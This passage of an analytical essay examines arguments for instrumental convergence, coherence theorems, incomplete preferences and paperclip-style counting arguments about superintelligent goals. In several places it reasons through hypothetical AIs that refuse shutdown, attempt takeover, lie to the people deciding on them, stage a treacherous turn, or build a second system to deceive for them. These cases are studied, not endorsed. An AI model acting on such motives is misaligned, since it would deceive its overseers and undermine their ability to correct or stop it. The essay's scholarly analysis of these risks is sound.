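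This makes the result very broad, but its condition is also easy to satisfy. A program that ignores its settings and picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random satisfies it, because the program survives two times out of three, yet it would be odd to say that such a program wants power. The larger set of options also doesn't have to involve power in the ordinary sense. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same counting to the first move in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that maximises immediate reward will, for most reward functions, do one of four things other than press "down".

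Engineers also don't choose reward functions at random from a set of rearrangements. If they choose one that makes the AI accept shutdown, knowing that most rearrangements of it would make the AI resist doesn't help predict what the AI will do. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will be easier to redirect towards different tasks, and therefore more likely to produce power-seeking agents. This is a reasonable worry about mistakes, since a careless engineer could choose any of the rearrangements. But it doesn't tell us how likely a particular system is to end up with a given goal, and Turner and Tadepalli caution that a trained system may not pursue its reward function at all.

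### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He randomly assigns each possible world a degree to which it satisfies her. The expected degree is the same for every world, high and low values are equally likely, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. He then asks whether Sia, given n options, has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one. This is a weak test, because an option can pass it and still be unlikely.

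In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. The probability of staying on in the tree is 3/4 only because the AI there makes a second choice after it stays on. If chance picked among Shared, Computers and Bare instead, the AI would be comparing the utility of Quiet with the average utility of the other three, and under Gallow's assumptions each is equally likely to be higher.

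Gallow finds that Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent AI, generally leans towards options that allow more choices later, other things being equal. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and faces the same choice each day for a long time. She will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or take on new desires that will certainly make her choose a. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her only one. If the strengths of her desires for all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects this bias to carry over to many other decisions, though not all. For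 example, suppose Sia wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right-hand one, and pressing that restores her original desire. Letting her goals change is then the best way to achieve her original goal.

The remaining bias is towards options that leave less to chance. An option that is certain to lead to one world has that world's utility, which may be very high or very low. An option that spreads its probability over many worlds has the average of their utilities, which tends to lie near the middle. In a set of three or more, the options whose utilities are more likely to be extreme are more often the best, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with normally distributed utilities, Sia's chances of choosing three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

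Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. If Sia enhances her mind, she may leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what her enhanced self would choose. Gallow also gives an example in which the bias towards later choices doesn't favour survival. In each round of a game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose there are ten rounds and she settles on a plan at the start. Ten of the eleven possible plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play at least once. If she plans to play all ten rounds, she has about an 84 per cent chance of dying.

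Gallow also makes an objection that doesn't depend on random desires. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. Bostrom's definition concerns what would be useful to have, but to predict behaviour we need to know what is worth pursuing. The four-outcome tree shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the AI's attempt to stay on succeeds with probability q, and failure leads to an outcome worth 0 to any agent. If the four utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the attempt is worth making with probability 3q/4, which is 37.5 per cent if q is one half.

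Many of these results depend on Gallow's assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are unrelated. The pi-calculator violates this assumption because it is indifferent between any two worlds that contain the same number of decimals, and random sampling would almost never produce such an agent. Gallow's method therefore provides little information about agents with simple goals, and it does not show that they would fail to seek resources. He grants the assumption to Bostrom for the sake of argument and does not claim that real AIs would have random desires. He concludes that the biases he found do not by themselves support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

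### Why power does not rank every option

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the claim about power without assuming rewards or a particular environment. His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, so each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries to choose from. The wider the set, the more power the agent has. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent one outcome with certainty, and each position in the tree corresponds to a region of the triangle.

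A random agent, for Tarsney, maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling utilities among outcomes changes no probabilities, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and complete indifference between all outcomes does have probability zero. He doesn't assume independence, which makes his agents more varied than Gallow's. He proves how they would choose between two positions, X and Y, under four definitions of "wider":

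| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose X |
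| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Is more likely to choose X |

Tarsney uses these results to recover several of the goals that Gallow could not. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and can choose others too. Free information never narrows the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power may widen the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealisation.

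Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow includes Sia's choices in his description of a world, so a world in which she lives and does nothing is different from one in which she dies, and she might prefer either. Tarsney treats the two as the same if the final outcomes are the same. His description seems closer to the truth for an agent with a narrow goal such as counting decimals, while Gallow's is closer for an agent that cares how it acts.

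If the AI in the tree could stay on and still bring about Quiet later by switching itself off, no agent would do better by accepting shutdown now. The quarter of agents that rank Quiet first would be indifferent, and if they chose by tossing a coin, the overall probability of staying on would be 7/8.

Real options rarely stand in any of the four relations, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure can give every position a score for power such that a random agent would always tend towards the higher score. In his example with four outcomes, an agent can have either a veto, which removes one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each, or a boost, which raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

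An easy-to-please agent wants only to avoid one outcome, which it values at 0, and values the other three at 1. To this agent the veto is worth 1 and the boost 5/6. A hard-to-please agent wants only one outcome, which it values at 1, and values the other three at 0. To this agent the veto is worth 1/3 and the boost 1/2. If the outcome each agent singles out is equally likely to be any of the four, a population of either type is symmetric, and so is a mix of the two. A random agent will almost certainly take the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Any score that ranks one option above the other, or ranks them equally, is therefore wrong for some symmetric population.

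The pi-calculator values little besides Computers, so it would take the boost. The steward is indifferent, since both options are worth 2/3 to it. To predict an agent's choice, an observer has to know something about its final goals, even if only whether it finds most outcomes acceptable. Instrumental convergence was meant to make predictions possible without such knowledge, but it can't do so in this case.

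### Agents within reach of absolute power

The difficulty shrinks when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with this power can choose its favourite outcome without weighing a veto against a boost, so no position can be worth more to it, whatever its utility function. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in expected utility, so coming close is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more predictive for a superintelligence with a good chance of taking control than for one competitor among many. In a world with many powerful agents, pursuing power is risky and often means giving up other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life, to use Tarsney's example.

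An agent with a good chance of gaining control may still choose not to try. Suppose an AI can either cooperate with people or attempt a takeover. If the attempt succeeds, the AI can choose any of the four outcomes, and if it fails, the result is worth 0 to it. As in the gambles described earlier, the steward would give up Quiet only if success were very likely, while the pi-calculator would give up Quiet or Shared even if success were very unlikely. If cooperation leads to Shared, the steward never attempts a takeover because it has nothing to gain. Tarsney's conclusion includes the same exceptions, since it holds that near-absolute power tempts most agents unless they already expect something very good without it or stand to lose a lot by seeking it.

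Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each would have absolute power over the toppings without taking any from the rest. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss, so a superintelligence that sought power would also have a reason to weaken people's control. He does not prove when this happens. He also allows that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. This possibility keeps the predictions from being certain, but an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences would consider that no more likely than the agent liking it.

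### Sharadin on moderate and extreme resources

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's claim about resources fails once we specify what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural definition is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline. Philosophers have proposed comparing the action with doing nothing, with not doing that action, or with the chances just beforehand, and Sharadin finds counterexamples to all of these. Against the first, suppose someone will get a job provided he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin proposes instead that taking one action rather than another promotes a goal if success is more likely given the first action than given the second.

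Bostrom's claim must then also specify what acquiring resources is being compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if a superintelligence is likely to face that choice. Sharadin remarks that a guaranteed basic income for machines would prevent that choice from arising. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more dangerous, but it's not true that this would promote almost any goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On that view, extra resources promote a goal only if the goal is itself about resources.

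One reply is that the pi-calculator can always use more computers, unlike an agent that wants a stick of gum. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended in this way. Even for an open-ended goal, having extreme resources is different from seeking them, because seeking them is harder than seeking moderate resources and can go more badly wrong.

Sharadin is right that a preference for more over less doesn't amount to a plan to take everything. His argument is weaker against the versions of convergence that use expected utility. Tarsney's 2025 paper doesn't rely on a definition of promotion. According to its result on interiority, every agent that isn't wholly indifferent will want extra resources if they let it shift even a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whichever outcomes those are. This applies to modest goals too, as long as success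 is never quite certain. An AI that wants one stick of gum might be 99.9 per cent sure of getting it and still have a use for a spare dollar. But the gain is tiny, and a small downside or risk would cancel it. So whether an agent goes on to acquire extreme resources depends on how much more it could gain from them and what it would have to risk, and both depend on its final goal.

### From means to end states

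Suppose the observer of the four-outcome tree starts by giving each outcome a probability of 1/4 of being the AI's favourite, then sees the AI refuse to be switched off. He can now rule out Quiet, and the probability of each remaining outcome rises to 1/3. But he has learned nothing about whether the AI prefers Shared or Computers, which is what people would most want to know.

The predictions that survive Gallow's and Tarsney's scrutiny are about intermediate states. An agent will often prefer to keep running, with its goals intact and plenty of options, because of what it could do later. It need not value any of these things in the final outcome. Unless training has made resources a final goal, the pi-calculator would use up its last power station to compute one more decimal. Even an agent that ranked the four outcomes in the reverse of the steward's order would want the same control over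 which one came about.

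## Whether a superintelligence must have a consistent ranking

Tarsney's and Gallow's results are about agents that have a utility function. If a superintelligence had no consistent ranking, those results would not apply to it directly, and there might be no outcome that it ranks first. Many writers on AI safety have tried to rule this out by arguing that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised a utility function, because an agent with inconsistent preferences would needlessly give up things it values.

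### A dollar for each swap

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A and will pay a dollar for any swap that gives it something it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The agent then accepts B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. It has A again but has lost three dollars. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

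An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even without a trader to exploit it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* quotes Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. Yudkowsky, who wrote the paper, also points out that three pizza toppings can be ranked in six consistent orders, and that someone with any of these rankings avoids paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. The money pump is therefore a reason to expect a consistent order, but it doesn't indicate which one.

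In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the general argument in three steps. First, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Second, sufficiently advanced AIs will not pursue dominated strategies. Third, such AIs will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility. Thornley thinks the first step is false.

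### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem that people cite most often comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. The steward from the earlier sections, with utilities of 1.0 for Shared, 0.9 for Quiet, 0.1 for Computers and 0 for Bare, satisfies all four.

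| Axiom | Requirement | Example from the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It can compare Quiet with an even chance of Shared or Bare |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | It prefers Shared to Quiet and Quiet to Computers, so it prefers Shared to Computers |
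| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, adding the same chance of Z to both makes no difference to which it prefers | It prefers an even chance of Shared or Bare to an even chance of Quiet or Bare |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble is worse | It prefers a 95 per cent chance of Shared, with Bare otherwise, to Quiet, but prefers Quiet to a 50 per cent chance |

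Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities or even represent them internally.

The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies or losing money, and it doesn't imply that any actual agent satisfies the axioms. It also doesn't restrict which world states an agent ranks above others.

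Thornley finds the same kind of gap in the other theorems that people cite. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they only show that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

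To connect the axioms to real agents, people usually try to construct a money pump against anyone who violates them. This is hard to do for continuity. An agent that won't accept any chance of Bare would pay a dollar to remove a 10 per cent chance of it, and the same dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. This seems extravagant, but the agent gets something it wants for each dollar, so it has no guaranteed loss.

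The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument more broadly in his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* According to a summary by Riley Harris, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. An AI might remain exploitable even if its developers work hard to make it competent, because removing a flaw takes effort and they have little reason to remove one that nobody will be able to exploit.

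### Preferences over whole histories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes. These could be world states or histories (complete sequences of events, including the agent's own actions). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that if the outcomes are histories, the theorem excludes no behaviour.

The proof starts by listing what any given agent would do in every situation. It then defines a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The agent scores the maximum at every step, so it maximises this utility function. The construction works even for a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues similarly that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent might rate its actual history above every other. The construction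 is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function can fit any behaviour, but it needs no strange planner because the agent is a perfect maximiser.

The victim of the money pump also counts as coherent on this view. Having A after three swaps and having A after none are different histories, and the agent may prefer the first. An essay from AI Impacts compares this with air travel. Someone who pays to fly abroad and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been exploited if she wanted the trip.

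If only the final world state matters, the three dollars are a loss. So the prediction that a capable agent won't pay to trade in a circle depends on restricting its preferences to states, and the theorem doesn't include that restriction. Even that restriction may not be enough, because a world state includes the trader's ledger, and a ledger with three sales differs from one with none. To call the agent's behaviour a mistake, an observer has to assume that the agent doesn't care about the ledger.

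In the discussion below Thornley's post, Shah says there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals, but that they aren't coherence arguments. One such argument is that developers often reward a system for its results, such as a program that runs correctly. A system that went in circles would produce worse results, so training would tend to remove the habit even if it maximized some utility function. This is a good reason to expect preferences about results, but it depends on how developers train their systems, so someone who knew only that a system was intelligent could not use it.

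Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because they can make some behaviours less likely. Suppose that 20 of 100 early systems go round in circles, 19 because of a mistake in their preferences and one because it likes circling. If the 19 notice and correct the mistake, only one system still circles. A forecaster should then expect much less circling, even though circling is consistent with some utility function.

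Grace seems right that this is enough for a forecast. The strength of the effect depends on how common the unusual tastes are, and we can't learn that from coherence arguments. The pressure also acts only on systems that already have preferences.

### An egg, a dollar and a wedding album

Thornley's own objection is to completeness. An agent that must choose between X and Y will choose something even if its preferences are incomplete. It can lack a preference between them in two ways. It may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which it doesn't regard either option as at least as good as the other.

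A small improvement to one of two options shows whether someone is indifferent between them or has a gap in her preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Now suppose she has to choose between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg (A+), she will prefer A+ to A, but she may still have no preference between A+ and B. If so, she has a gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to give both A and A+ the same number as B, yet give A+ a higher number than A.

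A money pump for this case, which Thornley takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, has two steps. The agent has A+ and can swap it for B, then swap B for A. It may make the first swap because it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and the second because it doesn't prefer B to A. It then has A, an egg, when it could have kept A+, an egg and a dollar.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this agent can refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes that it avoid the loss by never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. After giving up A+ for B, the agent can't take A under this rule, because it prefers A+ to A, so it keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A to B.

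Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent choose something it likes less, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would force it to take Z, the worse option, only if it preferred Y to Z but also preferred X to Y, so that Y was forbidden. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to Z. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down.

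In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences. Shah disagrees about how much this weakens the argument. He gives a short proof that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cycles like the one from A to B to C. Thornley accepts the proof, but replies that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The agent in Shah's proof also puts a price on every possible swap, which already rules out gaps in its preferences.

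An agent that follows Thornley's rule is hard to predict from its present options alone. Suppose it must choose between the egg (A) and the album (B). If it has already turned down A+, the rule forbids A, so it chooses B. If it has instead turned down the album with a dollar added, the rule forbids B, so it chooses A. The final options are the same in both cases, so an observer also needs to know what the agent turned down earlier. If it has turned down nothing relevant, its preferences allow either choice.

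A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* was unconvinced and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One possibility is a translation system that always prefers a better translation to a worse one but has no preferences about how a country should be governed. It could be very good at its job. The example is less persuasive for an agent that people have put in charge of many things, because it will repeatedly have to compare them.

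### Searching for something nobody has seen

In *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, Villarreal doubts that world states are the right objects of a superintelligence's preferences. He uses a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, who call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. A superintelligence that advanced science would have to be open-ended. Villarreal argues that it would therefore take functions as its goals, meaning operations, such as a search, whose results it can't know in advance.

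In his model, one function turns sensor data into internal variables, a second describes how those variables relate, and a third ranks the possibilities. The system builds its model before it has the data it will apply that model to. Depending on the data, the same operation might belong first, fourth or tenth in the ranking.

Villarreal gives the example of a scientist who looks for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting, or only a Nobel Prize. She ranks these results very differently and has no idea which is most likely, but she searches anyway because she values the search. Villarreal concludes that the scientist's preferences are incoherent but that her strategy is still not dominated.

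A search with both good and bad possible results involves no contradiction. Expected utility theory treats it like a lottery ticket, averaging the value of the results weighted by their probabilities. Villarreal replies that at the frontier of knowledge any probabilities would be arbitrary, and so would the average. That may be true, but then the scientist seems to have a preferential gap between searching and not searching, which is Thornley's case. If she values the search for its own sake, she has a preference about how her history goes, which is Shah's case. Neither case makes her incoherent in the sense of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

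Novelty complicates rankings of world states. A proof is new only the first time somebody finds it, so an agent that wants to discover new things can't judge a state without knowing what came before it, although books and memories in that state may contain most of the history it needs.

### End states and ways of acting

An agent can also care about how it acts. Suppose a steward can bring about Shared only by lying to the people who decide whether to build the computer. If it tells the truth, they will refuse, and the result will be Quiet. Suppose also that the lie would leave no trace, so the final state would be the same as if the people had agreed after hearing the truth.

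A steward that cares only about end states will lie, because lying leads to Shared, which it values at 1.0, while telling the truth leads to Quiet, which it values at 0.9. An honest steward with the same ranking will tell the truth and get Quiet. Someone who knew that ranking perfectly, but nothing else about the honest steward, would wrongly predict that it would lie and get Shared.

A utility function over histories can include honesty. If each lie subtracts 0.3 from a history's utility, lying is worth 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the steward tells the truth. But it would still lie if doing so improved the outcome by more than 0.3. For example, if telling the truth would lead to Bare and lying would lead to Quiet, it would lie, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 is more than Bare's 0. A steward that refused to lie whatever the consequences would need a different utility function, such as one that ranks every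 history without a lie above every history with one.

Wanting to be honest also differs from wanting there to be few lies. An agent that wants there to be few lies would tell one lie to prevent five, and might want to control what everybody else says. An agent that just won't lie has no such reason to seek control. It may also admit to its testers what it wants instead of attempting a treacherous turn.

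A preference against lying could be fragile in a very capable agent. If it covers only the agent's own lies, an agent that also cares strongly about end states has a reason to build a second system that lies for it. To prevent this, the preference would also have to cover arranging for others to lie, and remain strong enough to outweigh the gains from deception.

A ranking of world states describes an agent well to the extent that its preferences between states determine what it does. It fits the pi-calculator well. For the honest steward, it describes part of what the agent cares about but leaves out the part that decides some of its most important choices. Rewarding a system for completing long tasks encourages preferences about results, while training it on examples of honest answers encourages a way of acting. The resulting goals may hold only in some contexts.

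### Whether agents would fill the gaps

Even if an agent can function with incomplete preferences, it may do better by completing them. John Wentworth once argued that an agent could have incomplete preferences without pursuing a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and David Lorell retract this claim and argue that such an agent has a reason to complete its preferences.

John and David imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, from best to worst, John ranks pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, while David ranks anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom. They get a few chances to swap their pizza for another with a random topping, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

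Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Some mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy and some anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni. If the two numbers are equal, the net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want.

The two kinds of swap may not be possible equally often, so Wentworth and Lorell make the contract random. Suppose that, over 100 evenings, mushroom could be swapped for anchovy on 20 and anchovy for pepperoni on 40 others. John gives up his veto for certain, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same while pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings.

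Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third option. Once no such case remains, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Their argument, which they present as a sketch, assumes that both parties expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

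The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, so they are stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. An agent that had the same preferences but compared whole plans could choose among plans that end with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. It would avoid the loss by rejecting the mushroom plan, because it prefers pepperoni, and it could choose either of the others without deciding which it liked more, so its preferences would still have a gap.

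Planning ahead may still make the agent look like a utility maximiser. If it can also randomise among plans, any plan that is not dominated maximises some weighted average of John's and David's utilities. An observer watching it carry out one such plan couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had settled on those weights. The observer could tell them apart only if the agent used different weights in its next decision. An agent that repeatedly changed weights could again miss gains that both John and David wanted.

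The pressure on an agent to have a consistent ranking also depends on what it loses without one. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no equally strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on past trades. The other replies that an agent with such preferences misses available gains, and that he expects very capable AIs not to do this. This reply is plausible for a superintelligence that makes many high-stakes decisions. How far training already makes AI systems' preferences consistent is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' choices are.

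Developers might also want to keep some gaps in an AI's preferences. Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI easier to shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly in response. If their argument is right, such an AI might have a reason to fill in the gap its designers were relying on.

An agent's original preferences don't determine how it would fill the gaps in them. Wentworth and Lorell leave this to bargaining, and the terms depend on which offers the parties expect. In the example with 100 evenings, someone who fully knew both men's tastes still could not predict whether the pair would come to prefer pepperoni to anchovy or treat them as equal, because that depends on the coin toss.

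## The paperclip maximiser and the counting of possible goals

An agent could have consistent preferences and still rank outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. This paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of a superintelligence with an alien ranking. Some writers use it to show that such a ranking is possible, and others to argue that one is likely.

### Where the paperclips came from

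In March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that makes endless paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. Bostrom used the example in a conference paper that summer. He may have written it before Yudkowsky's message, so it is unclear who thought of the example first.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the paperclip example twice. He first treats two cases as possible: a superintelligence whose goal is to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, and one whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Later, he describes well-meaning programmers who get the goal system wrong, producing an AI that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

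According to LessWrong's wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case where people give an AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that seems arbitrary to humans. Many readers had thought the lesson was that people might tell an AI to make paperclips and get what they asked for. The wiki's editors renamed the example after the tiny molecular squiggles that the AI in Yudkowsky's version might want.

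The paperclip maximiser illustrates the orthogonality thesis well, but it would be a poor literal forecast. According to the wiki entry, paperclips suited the example partly because nobody is likely to build such a machine. But the entry also concludes that human values are unlikely to arise by themselves in a generic optimisation process, and that an AI nobody has made benevolent would be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. Both forecasts depend on how common different goals would be.

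### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky (2008) thinks that some startling forecasts require hardly any information. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* describes a news report about a new Australian lottery, in which a reporter asked a man in the street about his odds and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

The man had divided the possible results into two groups and given each a probability of one half. But in a lottery that draws six balls from 49, only one of the 13,983,816 combinations wins. If every combination is equally likely, his chance is about one in 14 million. "You won't win" sounds bold to someone who thinks the odds are even, but making that claim requires no idea of which balls will come up. Yudkowsky calls a claim like this an antiprediction.

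Yudkowsky gives another example, the aliens on television, most of whom have two arms, two legs and a human sense of humour. He thinks the prediction that real aliens won't have a sense of humour only rules out one small region of a very large space of possible minds. It sounds oddly specific because every mind we know has a sense of humour. A commenter objected that useful traits tend to appear repeatedly, and that even rhyme is useful because it makes poems easier to remember. If so, probability isn't spread evenly over the space, and the antiprediction is weaker than it looks.

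The same reasoning applies to goals. A final goal could be about decimals, paperclips, the colour of the Moon or almost anything else, and very few of the possibilities give any weight to human welfare. Someone who knows nothing about a superintelligence's goal should therefore expect it not to include human welfare. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes a passage claiming that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we see as worthwhile with the galaxy. That is very plausible for a utility function really generated at random. Whether it is plausible for a trained AI depends on whether and how training resembles a random draw.

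### Getting from "few" to "improbable"

Suppose there are 100 possible final goals, and only one gives weight to human welfare. Of the other 99, 30 are about other living things and 69 are about lifeless things such as paperclips. The probability a forecaster assigns to the welfare goal depends on how the forecaster groups the goals.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Probability of the welfare goal |
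|---|---|---|
| Human welfare; everything else | 2 | 1/2 |
| Human welfare; other living things; lifeless things | 3 | 1/3 |
| Each goal separately | 100 | 1/100 |

The goals are the same in every row. In each case the forecaster applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule doesn't specify what counts as one possibility.

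The forecaster could divide the goals in the last grouping further, so we can't prefer it for being the finest, as we might prefer counting individual combinations in a lottery. People disagree about what makes a life go well and about how to weigh one life against another, so he could list 99 versions of the welfare goal. If he leaves the other goals alone, the probability is 99/198, which is 1/2 again. Somebody else could then divide the paperclip goal by the size of the paperclips, and both could keep dividing indefinitely.

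Bertrand's paradox shows the same problem in geometry, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies it to forecasts about AI. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is chosen at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choosing the two ends at random on the circle gives 1/3.
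- Choosing a random radius, then a random point on it, and drawing the chord through that point at right angles to the radius gives 1/2.
- Choosing a random point anywhere inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things. The question has no single answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord.

A lottery has a correct way to count the possible outcomes because its machine makes every combination equally likely. The prediction "You won't win" therefore relies on information about how the machine works. A similar prediction about a superintelligence's goals would need information about how training produces goals.

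One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how much the choice of scale can matter. He suggests that an AI going from below human ability to far above it in less than a week only sounds extraordinary because people think on a human timescale, though he calls his version of this argument "pretty naive". A week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck times (a Planck time is an extremely short unit used in physics), and the age of the universe is about 10⁶¹. An even spread of probability is meant to express ignorance about how long the transition would take. If probability is spread evenly over the powers of ten between one Planck time and the age of the universe, the chance of a transition in under a week is about 49/61, or 80 per cent. If it is spread evenly over time itself, the chance is about one in 700 billion.

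### Belrose and Pope's parody

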